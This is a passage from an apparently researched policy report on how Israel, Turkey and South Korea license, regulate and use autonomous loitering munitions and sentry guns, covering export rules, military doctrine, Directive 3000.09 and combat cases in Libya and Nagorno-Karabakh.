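The first row counts approvals, while the others count applications, including any that DECA refused, so the table can't be used to calculate how often DECA refuses. In 2026, 44 per cent of the marketing applications concerned Europe and 36 per cent Asia. If the number of marketing applications falls once the exemptions take effect, it will mostly be because companies no longer have to apply.

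If a sale is exempt from the marketing licence, DECA loses its chance to intervene early. At the marketing stage, an official can ask for a firing lock before IAI has promised the customer anything. By the time IAI applies for the export licence, the contract may already specify the software. The exemption also removes one of the two triggers for requiring the buyer's signed declaration. It isn't public whether the Mini Harpy would qualify for the exemption, which would depend on its classification and the buyer's country.

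The argument for the reform is that officials waste time on routine products. In DECA's *Message from Director*, Racheli Chen writes that the agency wants to cut bureaucracy and concentrate on sensitive products. That focus could improve scrutiny of a weapon like the Mini Harpy, if DECA counts it as sensitive. The agency has cut processing times by dozens of days, according to The Jerusalem Post, while adding about 200 exporters and 400 products to its registers in 2026.

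The ministry has also promised stricter enforcement, but its record on a related problem is poor. In December 2025 the State Comptroller of Israel published parts of *Aspects of the Ministry of Defense's Supervision and Control of Defense Companies* (2025), an audit that covers the agents whom arms companies pay to win foreign contracts. Companies promised these agents hundreds of millions of dollars for deals made from 2022 to 2024, but the ministry didn't require exporters to give it information about the agents. In one deal that began in 2020, officials learned "by chance" who the agent was and how high the fee would be, and refused to let the deal go ahead on those terms. The audit was about the risk of corruption, but a ministry that doesn't know who is negotiating a sale is also unlikely to know what that person has told the buyer about the operator's role.

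Baram also has two competing roles. As director general, he is a licensing authority under the law, and he is leading the drive for more than $20 billion of exports in 2026.

### Turkey: a permit from the defence ministry

If STM sells Kargu drones to a foreign army, it applies to Turkey's Ministry of National Defence for a permit. Turkey told the OSCE, a European security organisation, that the legal basis for these permits is Law 5201 of 2004 and a regulation of 2007. The ministry publishes the list of weapons that need a permit. The list for 2023, Turkish Ministry of National Defence's *5201 Sayılı Kanun Gereğince Kontrole Tâbi Tutulacak Harp Araç ve Gereçleri* (2022), also incorporates two international control lists, so a military drone needs a permit even if Turkey's own entries omit it.

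On the Turkish Ministry of National Defence's application form, the *İhracat İzin Belgesi*, a company gives the reason for the export, the country and the receiving organisation. It also marks the export as permanent or temporary, and a drone sent abroad for a demonstration would presumably be temporary. Unlike Israel, Turkey doesn't appear to require a separate marketing licence, so STM could discuss the Kargu's functions with a customer before any official sees the proposed sale.

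The Defence Ministry also approves end-user certificates, while the Trade Ministry licenses goods with both civilian and military uses, according to the Turkish Ministry of National Defence's *Silah İhracat Kontrol Rejimleri* (2020). An application to export a complete Kargu would therefore go to the Defence Ministry, while an application for a commercial camera for a similar drone might go to the Trade Ministry. The Trade Ministry names the destination, end use and end user as its key criteria. An official could ask about autonomy when assessing end use, but the criteria don't require it.

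Diplomats have had a weaker role. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says that Turkey's Foreign Ministry advises on re-exports but does not issue licences. TurDef's *Turkish MFA Becomes First Step for Defence Export* reported a bill that would require the Foreign Ministry's agreement before the defence ministry could allow an export. This would give Turkish diplomats a veto, which Israeli diplomats lack.

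For a large sale, the wishes of Turkey's president probably matter more than the formal procedure. The procurement agency that promotes exports answers to him, and Baykar's chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, is his son-in-law. Companies can also refuse sales for political reasons. Baykar's chief executive, Haluk Bayraktar, said in 2022 that Baykar would not supply drones to Russia because the company supported Ukraine.

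Turkey publishes its control lists and export totals, but not a list of licences, refusals or end-use conditions. Any system built around company applications can also miss weapons that the army moves itself. United Nations experts reported Kargu drones in Libya, and if the Turkish army brought them from its own stocks, the manufacturer, STM, may never have had to apply for a permit.

### South Korea: one agency with several roles

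In South Korea, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), the arms procurement agency, licenses military exports under two laws. The Defense Acquisition Program Act covers items that the government has designated as defence materials, and the Foreign Trade Act covers other military goods on the country's control lists.

A South Korean company that wants to export a major defence item needs preliminary approval before it starts talks, and another before it enters an international tender. DAPA can therefore intervene before a contract exists, as DECA can in Israel. A company like DoDAAM, which makes the Super aEgis II sentry gun, would then apply for the export licence with details of the contract and the user. DAPA can restrict exports to protect national security or international peace, or to avoid a diplomatic dispute. None of these grounds concerns how the gun selects a target,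 although an automatic firing mode could be relevant to any of them.

DAPA sometimes stops sales. In January 2014 it decided against further exports of tear gas to Bahrain, citing political instability, deaths from the gas and complaints from human rights groups. It also controls resale. Poland needed South Korea's consent to send Ukraine its Krab howitzers because they use a South Korean chassis, and a DAPA official confirmed in 2023 that the agency had consented. These cases suggest that South Korea restricts its exports more than its reputation for selling without political conditions implies. But neither case involved autonomous weapons, and Seoul doesn't publish a list of licences that would show how it has handled sales of sentry guns.

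DAPA is well placed to ask about autonomy. It oversees the state's Agency for Defense Development, which, according to SIPRI, has supplied most of the designs that South Korean arms companies manufacture. Where the state designed a weapon, its engineers should know whether the software can fire without a command. The drawback, as in Israel, is that the government that licenses these exports also promotes them, partly to lower the cost of equipping its own army.

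### A condition for one technology

Israel already sets a special condition for exporting cyber and intelligence systems. According to WorldECR's *States must sign new Israeli spyware end-user declaration*, the buying state must sign a declaration before DECA issues the export licence. DECA tightened the declaration after allegations about the spyware Pegasus and after the United States put Pegasus's maker, NSO Group, on a trade blacklist.

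DECA could write a similar declaration for loitering munitions, in which the buyer might promise that an operator will confirm every target, or that its army will use the autonomous mode only against radars at sea. The promise would be hard to check, but breaking it would give Israel grounds to refuse further licences. The spyware case suggests that a government adds such a condition when a scandal threatens its companies' business. The reports about the Kargu in Libya are not known to have led Turkey to add one, and the clause on transfers in the Geneva report of September 2026 doesn't oblige any of the three governments to do so.

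### The three international arrangements

Licensing officials also use lists and rules that governments have agreed on. The Arms Trade Treaty is a binding agreement on when states must refuse to export conventional weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods to control. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of 35 states, tries to limit the spread of missiles and large drones.

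| | Israel | South Korea | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | Signed in 2014, not ratified | Party since 2017 | Signed in 2013, not ratified |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Voluntary adherent | Founding member | Founding member |
| MTCR | Voluntary adherent | Member since 2001 | Member since 1997 |

A voluntary adherent follows the rules but has no vote on them. Israel has also written the lists into its own law, so an Israeli exporter that ignores them can go to prison. Israel's adherence may therefore affect companies as much as Turkey's membership does.

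Only the treaty sets out when a government must refuse an export. A party may not approve one if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. In other cases, it must assess the risk that the weapons will contribute to serious violations of international humanitarian law, and refuse if that risk is "overriding". An official could consider autonomy in this assessment. For example, if a buyer planned to send munitions over a town to attack any vehicle that their software classifies as military, the official would have to ask how often the software mistakes a bus for an army truck.

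Of the three exporters, only South Korea has to make that assessment under the treaty. The treaty's minimum coverage follows the categories of the UN Register, so a party may be able to leave out a short-range munition like the Kargu. The treaty also doesn't apply when a state moves its own weapons abroad for its own use.

Wassenaar's munitions list covers far more. It includes missiles, bombs, drones designed for military use, guns of all the relevant calibres and equipment for aiming them. The Harpy, the Kargu, Iron Dome and the Super aEgis II are all on it. The list also includes software specially designed to operate listed weapons, which should cover an update that adds an autonomous mode. These weapons are listed because they are military equipment, so versions without an autonomous mode are listed too. Under Wassenaar, each government decides whether to approve a sale.

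The MTCR sorts drones by range and payload. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence's *Füze Teknolojileri Kontrol Rejimi Eki*, a translation of the regime's technical annex, puts complete drones in the strictest category if they have a range of at least 300 kilometres and can carry at least 500 kilograms. Members are supposed to refuse most exports in that category. Drones that fly as far but carry less, such as the Harop with its small warhead, fall in a second category with weaker controls. The Kargu's range is too short for either category. The thresholds were set out of concern about nuclear warheads and have little to do with autonomy.

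Turkey has exported drones even in the strictest category. Baykar's Akıncı, a much larger armed drone than the TB2, falls into that category because it carries about 1,500 kilograms and can fly far more than 300 kilometres. Saudi Arabia agreed in 2023 to buy it and build it locally. Human crews choose the Akıncı's targets, so these sales are evidence of how governments treat large armed drones, but not of what they accept in autonomous ones.

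The United States has also loosened its reading of the rules. In 2020 it began treating slower large drones as part of the less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of such drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft. Shibolet's *Q1 2026 International Trade Regulation Update* (2026) reports that since January 2026, Commerce Department rules have let exporters send some less sensitive drones with under an hour's endurance to a wider group of friendly countries without a licence. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* describes a further easing of the department's rules in August, which covers some civilian, dual-use and military drones and components.

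According to Steptoe, the US made the August change because buyers can now get some of these items elsewhere and the government wants American companies to compete. This is the clearest sign that foreign sales have changed a great power's written rules. But China sells more small drones and parts than anyone else, so the Commerce Department may have had Chinese competitors in mind more than Turkish or Israeli ones. The changes also concern drones in general and don't specify what degree of autonomy is acceptable.

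### The United States and the Chinese Harpys

China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s. In 2004 it sent some back to IAI for servicing under the contract. The US Defense Department suspected that IAI was upgrading them and demanded that Israel not return them. Israel replied that the work was routine maintenance.

The Harpy reportedly contained no American parts, so Washington couldn't stop the work by refusing to license a component. It used Israel's wider dependence on the United States instead. The Pentagon suspended Israel from cooperation on the F-35 fighter and held up other joint projects. In August 2005 the two governments reached an understanding that Israel would consult Washington about sensitive exports. Israel reportedly returned the munitions to China without upgrading them.

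The dispute also changed Israeli institutions. Israel set up DECA in 2006 and passed the export control law in 2007. Port2Port's *Israel Passes New Export Control Law* (2007) reports that the ministry had spent more than two years coordinating the law with exporters, the United States and other allies. That work began at about the time of the dispute, though Israel may have wanted a modern law anyway.

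Washington objected because China might have used the Harpys against Taiwanese or American radars in a war. It raised no comparable objection when India, South Korea and Turkey bought Harpys, which selected their own targets regardless of the buyer. The case is therefore strong evidence of a rule against arming China, but it provides no evidence of a rule against selling autonomous weapons.

### Canada's sensors and Turkey's replacement

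For years the TB2's targeting camera was the MX-15D, a turret made by L3Harris Wescam in Ontario. Canada restricted arms exports to Turkey in 2019 after Turkish forces entered north-eastern Syria, but made an exception for some of these turrets in 2020.

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan used TB2s against Armenian forces in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and video of the strikes appeared to come from the Canadian turrets. Canada suspended the permits in October. In April 2021 it cancelled 29 of them because it had concluded that Turkey had broken its assurances about where the turrets would go and how they would be used. The TB2 is at most semi-autonomous, but the cancellation shows how a country can enforce an end-use condition when it supplies a part the weapon can't work without.

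The Turkish company Aselsan had been developing a substitute turret, called CATS, for years. Baykar test-fired a weapon from a TB2 fitted with it in November 2020, a month after Canada suspended permits. CATS was reportedly heavier than the Canadian turret, but Baykar kept selling the TB2 to new customers. Canada resumed issuing permits case by case in January 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO, but by then Baykar no longer depended on them.

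Canada is a middle power, so a country doesn't have to be large to stop a sale if it makes a part the weapon needs. But a cut-off gives the customer a reason to make the part at home, so the supplier can use this power fully only once. Aselsan also gained a product it can supply for other drones.

### Foreign leverage in 2025 and 2026

Foreign governments have been losing leverage over sales of small autonomous munitions. A Kargu needs a camera, a processor, batteries and small electric motors, and many countries make these parts. If one government refuses to supply a part, STM can probably find another supplier or a Turkish substitute. Buyers can also turn to a growing number of other sellers. Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues warned in 2020 that suppliers in such a market may be tempted to loosen their own restrictions.

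Recent European restrictions on Israel have been partial or brief. In September 2024 Britain suspended some arms exports but exempted parts for the F-35. The High Court rejected a challenge in June 2025 (Stavrianakis, *Why the UK Government was Taken to Court Over Arms Sales*). In August 2025 Germany stopped approving exports that Israel could use in Gaza, but it lifted the restriction in November. Forensis' *German Arms Exports to Israel* (2026) reports German licences for Israel worth €201.6 million in 2025 and €799.3 million in the first half of 2026. Forensis campaigns against these exports, but its figures come from German government data. A single large order could account for much of the increase. Germany is also a major customer for Israeli weapons, including the Arrow 3 missile defence system, which gives it a reason to avoid a long dispute.

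The United States still has much more leverage over large and jointly funded systems. Israel needs American consent to export Iron Dome and Arrow 3 because the United States helped pay for them. Israel obtained that consent in 2023 before selling Arrow 3 to Germany. Turkey lost an order from Pakistan for attack helicopters because Washington wouldn't license the export of their engines. In September 2025 Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, said that Congress had still not approved American engines for Turkey's new fighter, the Kaan. A jet engine takes many years to develop, so Turkey can't replace one as quickly as it replaced a camera.

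South Korea is exposed in the same way. SIPRI notes that American licensing rules on military technology could limit its exports, and the European Union's limit on foreign components gives the EU some influence over what South Korea can sell in Europe. Both rules depend on where the parts come from. A sentry gun made entirely from South Korean parts would escape the American rule whether or not it could fire autonomously, and a gun made mostly in Poland could satisfy the European rule.

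## What the exporters' own doctrine requires

Military doctrine is the guidance soldiers follow when they fight, usually set out in directives and manuals. For an autonomous weapon, it could specify which officer may switch on the autonomous mode, against which targets and for how long. Israel, South Korea and Turkey appear not to have published any such rules. Their public statements on human control are mostly submissions to the United Nations, and these don't bind their soldiers. So outsiders have to infer the rules from what officials say and from the weapons each army owns.

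### Israel: a human chain of command

In a 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, Israel argued that international law does not require "human control". It called such control "not an end in and of itself", though it accepted that control can help an army comply with international humanitarian law in some circumstances. On this view, an officer who launches a Harpy, a munition that selects radar targets without an operator, breaks the law only if the launch violates an existing rule, for example because the officer ignored signs that civilians were living next to the radar.

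Israel comes closer to describing a standard in a 2025 submission on military AI. It listed principles that states seemed to share, including operating AI "within a responsible chain of human command and control", and added that senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI in weapons and other high-consequence uses. Israel had recently endorsed a legally non-binding, American-led political declaration on military AI.

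A human chain of command is a much looser requirement than an operator in the loop. If a commander orders soldiers to launch a Harpy over a valley, the attack has a human chain of command, even though nobody has chosen the radar it will hit.

In April 2024, responding to press reports about its targeting software in Gaza, the Israeli army said that its internal directives require analysts to examine proposed targets independently. This statement is only weak evidence that the army requires an operator to approve every target of a Harop, because it concerned software that helps people identify targets and the army has not published the directives.

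### South Korea: new offices and unfinished rules

South Korea told the United Nations in 2025 that armed forces should maintain "appropriate human involvement" in military AI, including measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force". But the submission excluded lethal autonomous weapons, so it doesn't set a rule for a sentry gun that can fire automatically. South Korea used its firmest wording for nuclear weapons, which it doesn't have, calling human control crucial for every action critical to a decision to use them.

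In September 2024, South Korea also hosted a summit on military AI that produced a "blueprint for action". Joyce Lee reported in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* that the blueprint was more practical than the previous summit's document but still not legally binding.

South Korea has been creating offices that could write doctrine. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) describes a January 2026 reorganisation of the defence ministry that created a bureau for AI planning and a senior post to oversee AI adoption. A government committee also wanted a Defense AI Framework Act, which the National Assembly planned to pass by mid-2026. The act could bind the ministry and the armed forces, but it would settle the question of human control only if it included a rule on who selects targets.

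South Korea's published plans are mostly about adopting AI faster. According to Choi, the core of the National AI Strategy Committee's plan is to move military AI from experiments into permanent use. The final version, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), makes becoming an AI-based defence power one of twelve strategic fields. The Defense Ministry says participants at one of its policy meetings discussed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles and companies' access to military data. *In Compliance Magazine*, a trade publication, describes the country's ethical framework for military AI as still under development, although the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses has proposed five core principles.

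Choi reports that soldiers at the border, in units such as the 22nd Infantry Division, already rely on AI to check images from surveillance cameras. Judging by how officials describe it, the software seems to take over watching the screens, while soldiers still decide whether to fire. The army might automate more, according to Choi, because the population is shrinking and the military wants to use AI to decide faster on strikes against North Korean missiles. By 2029, Hanwha aims to finish developing a weapon that uses AI in flight to detect targets and launches attack drones at them. Before adopting it, the army will have to decide whether an operator must approve each target.

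### Turkey: missions authorised in advance

Turkey named human oversight as one of the challenges of military AI in its own 2025 submission and promised to keep supporting standards for the responsible use of autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said in Geneva in September 2026 that the Group's text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. She also said that one paragraph allowed autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation".

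It is unclear how this fits with the 2021 assurance by Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's procurement agency, that a person issues the "final order". An autonomous drone could comply with the procedure if that order can come before launch and name only an area and a type of target, but only a semi-autonomous drone could comply if the order must come after the drone has found its target. Turkey has not published the procedure. STM says the Kargu's operator performs the strike, but that describes the company's product, and Turkish officers may have stricter or looser rules.

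The Harpy, which Israel developed and South Korea and Turkey bought, is better evidence of what all three countries accept. Its operators don't choose the individual radar, so an army that intends to use it presumably has rules that let software choose. This suggests all three have accepted autonomous attacks on radars in at least some circumstances. They may still restrict such attacks to enemy territory or require a general's permission, and their rules for attacks on vehicles or people may be stricter.

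### Legal review of a new weapon

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

South Korea has been a party to the Protocol since 1982, but Israel and Turkey are not parties. In September 2026 Turkey's delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that each state should conduct the legal reviews mentioned in the Group's report "in accordance with its own obligations". Some lawyers argue that every state, party or not, has to review its weapons, because it can't otherwise be sure of obeying the rules on their use. Turkey could reject that argument without contradicting its delegate's statement.

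Article 36 doesn't specify who carries out the review or what evidence they need. Military lawyers usually lead it, with help from engineers and from officers who know how the army would use the weapon. Ideally, the review starts while the army is still setting its requirements, when changing the design is cheap, and finishes before soldiers receive the weapon.

Suppose a party to the Protocol wants to buy the Mini Harpy with its autonomous mode. Its lawyers would first check whether any treaty bans the munition, and none bans loitering munitions as such. They would then ask whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. To answer this, they would need test results showing how often the seeker mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, how far the munition travels while searching, and what it does when a radar goes silent. They could approve the mode with limits,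 such as using it only at sea or only where there are no civilian radars. If IAI later changed the recognition software, the lawyers would have to review the weapon again, because the earlier tests were done on different software.

This is consistent with Israel's 2024 submission, in which it objected to judging a weapon's legality by its capabilities alone. The same seeker may be lawful to use over open sea but unlawful next to an airport. But the lawyers can set sensible limits only if they know how the software behaves, and a foreign manufacturer may hold the test data and code.

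Whether Israel conducts such reviews is disputed. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, contrasts Israel with the United States, which has review procedures even though it is not a party to the Protocol. Yet in its 2025 submission, Israel recommended that states take steps "such as legal reviews". Its military lawyers may examine weapons without a formal procedure, or Israel may have recommended a practice that it doesn't consistently follow. South Korea's 2025 submission does not mention legal reviews, despite the country's treaty obligation, and South Korea has not published the results of any review of its sentry guns.

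A buyer that is a party to the Protocol has to review an imported weapon itself, whether or not the seller has reviewed it. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which bought Super aEgis II turrets, are parties. Azerbaijan and India, the known foreign buyers of the Harop, are not parties, and neither is Israel, so Article 36 did not require any of the three governments to review the weapon. Article 36 does not expressly mention weapons that a company develops only for export, so South Korea could argue that only the customer has to review them.

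### Directive 3000.09 as a published rule

Directive 3000.09, the 2012 American directive that supplied the most common definition of an autonomous weapon, is also a public rule on how the US Department of Defense may develop and use such weapons. The department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the whole department, including the armed services and combatant commands. Developers must design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

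The directive doesn't define an appropriate level, but it sets out a procedure. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. They need evidence from realistic tests, and a legal review at each stage. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

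Some weapons don't need senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode and supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or bases against sudden attack. The TB2 would probably not need approval if the US Army bought it, because a crew chooses every target. The version of the Mini Harpy with an autonomous mode would need approval, even if officers intended to always keep an operator in the loop.

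The directive sets requirements, but when the department released the 2023 version, an official said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

Because the directive's text is public, outsiders can compare it with what officials say about it. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is misleading, since the directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. Nobody outside the Turkish government can check Demir's description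 of Turkish procedure in the same way.

Outsiders know much less about how the department applies the rule. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the department as "largely unforthcoming". The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, though not the legal one, when the military urgently needs a weapon. Congress has since passed a provision on notifying Congress of waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a summary in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

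The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defence secretary that a rapid revision could endanger American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

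In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still apply the definition mainly to drones and munitions, although the choice of target increasingly depends on software that combines sensor data and assigns weapons. They want the update to extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets once a person has activated it. The directive would then apply to networks of sensors, software and weapons like those paragraph 25 probably covers.

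### Whether doctrine travels with the weapon

Baykar's instructors teach foreign crews to fly the TB2. Since the drone can't choose targets, the course has to teach crews to choose them. But it needn't include the Turkish army's rules on which officer approves a strike or how much civilian harm is acceptable, because the customer's army decides those things.

Manuals probably have a similar gap. The manufacturer of a munition with two modes has to explain how to select each mode, what the seeker can recognise and how to abort an attack. It might also warn that the software performs badly in towns. But this is safety information, which the buyer can ignore without breaking any of its own rules.

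Settings can affect conduct more reliably, because they work even if soldiers haven't read the manual. If IAI delivered Mini Harpys with the autonomous mode locked, soldiers without the code would have to choose each target. The list of radar signals that a Harpy attacks is another such setting. If the manufacturer compiles the list, it decides what counts as a military target, unless the buyer can edit the list. Public accounts of Harpy sales don't identify who compiles it.

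Advisers can teach procedures that a seller would not put in a manual. Turkey sent military personnel to support the Libyan government, the side that reportedly used the Kargu. They may have required a Turkish officer to give the final order to attack, or taught the Libyans to operate without that order. It is not publicly known whether they had any part in the drone's attacks.

Wealthy buyers with developed doctrine are likely to apply their own rules. The United States bought Iron Dome and Trophy from Israel, and Directive 3000.09 applies to both because it covers weapons the Defense Department acquires as well as those it develops. South Korea and Turkey bought the Harpy from Israel but have given no public sign of adopting Israeli rules with it, and Israel has published no such rules. A buyer with no doctrine of its own might rely more on the seller's training, but such armies usually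 publish even less.

American doctrine doesn't automatically apply to exported weapons either. The 2012 version of the directive left foreign sales to the department's ordinary procedures for approving technology transfers. The directive's requirements for human judgment bind the department's own personnel, so a foreign army that buys an American weapon doesn't have to follow them unless the terms of the sale require it.

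No publicly known contract for an Israeli, South Korean or Turkish weapon obliges the buyer to follow the seller's rules on human control. Arms contracts are usually secret, so such a clause may exist. All three governments could add one as an end-use condition.

The best-known attempt by a supplier to impose such a limit comes from Anthropic, an AI company that doesn't make weapons. The Pentagon wanted to remove from its contract Anthropic's safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. By then the department had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. An army buying a few dozen loitering munitions couldn't put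 that kind of pressure on IAI, but it could look for another supplier if it disliked a condition about operators.

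## How combat use makes a weapon acceptable

When an army uses one of these weapons in war, other governments can protest, and other armies can order the same weapon. Their reactions to combat use in Libya, the South Caucasus, South Asia, Sudan, the Gulf and Ukraine are the best available evidence on whether such use creates a de facto norm.

### From repeated use to a shared expectation

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) sets out the theory that combat use can make a weapon acceptable. Scholars had mostly studied how campaigners and diplomats create norms through argument. Bode and Huelss argue that norms also emerge from "patterned actions in social context", which for autonomous weapons means developing, testing, training with and using them.

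Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, such as human rights, which concern what is right, from procedural norms, which concern what works for an organisation. In an army, what works includes speed, obedience and keeping its own soldiers alive. They argue that procedures can change principles, although people usually assume that procedures only put principles into effect.

Suppose an army begins sending munitions over enemy territory to attack any radar that transmits. Engineers have already decided what the operator can see and stop, and after a few operations the method becomes routine. The army justifies it by its results, such as radars destroyed without losing a pilot, or nobody asks for a justification. Other armies see the advantage and copy the method so as not to fall behind. Finally, people come to expect it, so a commander who insists on approving each target has to explain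 the delay, and a diplomat who proposes a ban is asking governments to give up weapons they already own.

Bode and Huelss's main example is the American use of armed drones against suspected terrorists. Lawyers disputed the strikes, but 75 per cent of American voters approved of them in a 2013 poll. Other states can now cite the strikes as a precedent.

Bode and Huelss accept that the drone strikes do not meet the requirements of customary law, because too few states carry them out and there is no shared belief that the law allows them. But they argue that customary law is the wrong test of whether regular conduct has become a norm, because the practice still creates a status quo that is harder to challenge.

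That reply is right about the law, but a habit can also be hard to change without being a norm. Showing that the last step has happened requires evidence that governments expect the practice, such as blaming a state for not using a weapon or accepting "everyone does this" as an excuse. Bode and Huelss offer little evidence of this kind, since they are proposing a programme of research. They also acknowledge pressures in the other direction, noting that armies are built around control and that the American military has cancelled several autonomous weapons.

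The theory is also hard to test if both protest and silence can be made to fit it. It would be weakened if combat use drove customers away, if armies and sellers denied what the weapon had done, or if sellers removed the function that caused the controversy.

### Libya: a report, a denial and more customers

The best-known claim that an exported weapon chose human targets by itself rests on a few sentences in the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), from a UN investigation into breaches of the arms embargo. The Panel described an offensive that the government in Tripoli launched on 27 March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. It wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2.

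Given the word "or", drones with human pilots may have made all of these attacks. The Panel's statement that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link describes their programming rather than what they did. The main text gives no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu. It attributes heavy losses among Haftar's air-defence systems to drones and autonomous weapons together.

Even the date is uncertain. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) placed the Kargu's probable use in March 2020, when the offensive began, but the Panel's table of embargo violations lists the drone's transfer as identified on 27 May.

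Some early reports kept these doubts. The news article *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* noted that the Panel had not said whether anyone was hurt. In a passage preserved by the AI Incident Database, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote that the case would probably be a historic first "if anyone was killed". Others were less careful. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* said the Panel had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons, and quoted the key sentence with an ellipsis where the Panel had mentioned drones as the alternative. The case has since entered legal teaching through *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an entry in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook on the law of war.

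The campaigners objected to a machine attacking people without meaningful human control. The Panel found that Turkey had broken the arms embargo by transferring the drone, which would have been a violation however the drone chose its targets. STM and Turkish officials replied that a person gives the order to attack. No government is known to have stopped buying from STM because of the report. The company announced its first export contract for the Kargu four months later, and by 2025 the drone reportedly had users in more than ten countries.

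The Kargu's sales grew, but the case doesn't fit the theory well. The first step, autonomous use, is unproven. The second was a denial, which made sense only if STM and the Turkish government expected customers or other governments to object to a drone that chose human targets by itself. Judging by their public statements, the norm that a person must give the order was still strong in 2021.

The same table also records the transfer of a Harpy, the Israeli munition that selects radars by itself, to the side that was using the Kargu. The Panel dated the entry 6 April 2020 and named no state as responsible. The entry doesn't establish that anyone launched the Harpy. It attracted almost no public comment, although the Harpy's autonomy is much less in doubt than the Kargu's. People seem to worry far less about autonomous weapons that target radars than about those that target soldiers.

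### Nagorno-Karabakh: filmed strikes and new orders

Azerbaijan used Israeli loitering munitions, including Harops, and Turkish TB2 drones in its six-week war with Armenian forces in autumn 2020. It flew old, unpiloted An-2 biplanes towards Armenian positions so that air-defence crews would reveal themselves by tracking or firing at them. Harops and TB2s could then attack the launchers and radars. The Azerbaijani defence ministry published videos of the strikes almost daily.

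President Ilham Aliyev told Turkish television that the drones had reduced his army's casualties. Bode and Huelss describe this kind of justification, in which a military advantage also serves as a moral argument. Aliyev did not need to say whether people or software had selected the targets, and hardly anyone asked. TB2 crews choose their own targets, but the videos don't show whether a Harop's operator picked a target or approved one that the software had found.

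Armenia, Canada and Human Rights Watch objected to arms supplied or used in the war for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Armenia recalled its ambassador from Israel in the first week because Israel was arming Azerbaijan. Canada stopped supplying cameras for the TB2 because it believed Turkey had broken its promises about where they would go. Human Rights Watch condemned Azerbaijan's use of Israeli-made cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and which more than a hundred states have banned by treaty.

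Israel did act against one of its own companies in an earlier case. In 2017 employees of Aeronautics allegedly attacked an Armenian position with an Orbiter 1K, a loitering munition, while demonstrating it to Azerbaijani customers. Israel's defence ministry suspended the company's licence to export the munition to those customers, and later restored it. The allegation concerned a private company taking part in another country's war, not the munition's ability to attack without an operator.

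Orders came soon after the 2020 war. In February 2021 IAI announced contracts worth more than $100 million for loitering munitions, including Harops for customers in Asia. The TB2 had only about four foreign users before the war. In May 2021 Poland ordered 24, becoming the first NATO country to buy the drone from Turkey, and the Polish defence minister cited its record in recent wars.

The war was probably not the only reason for the orders. The TB2 had already done well in Syria and Libya and cost much less than American drones, and companies usually negotiate for months before they announce a contract. But the timing makes it hard to argue that the war hurt sales. The TB2's buyers were copying the use of cheap armed drones operated by human crews, so their orders are not evidence that they accepted machines choosing targets. The Harop orders could be evidence of that, but only if the buyers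 wanted the munition to attack without an operator's approval, and neither IAI nor its customers have said so.

### India, Pakistan and Sudan in 2025

During a four-day conflict in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air defences. Pakistan said that India had used Harops and reported shooting down 25 of them by the second day. It also reported that one civilian had been killed and four soldiers wounded. India said it had hit air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. It also accused Pakistan of sending several hundred drones across the border and said that, based on wreckage, they appeared to be Songars, a Turkish model.

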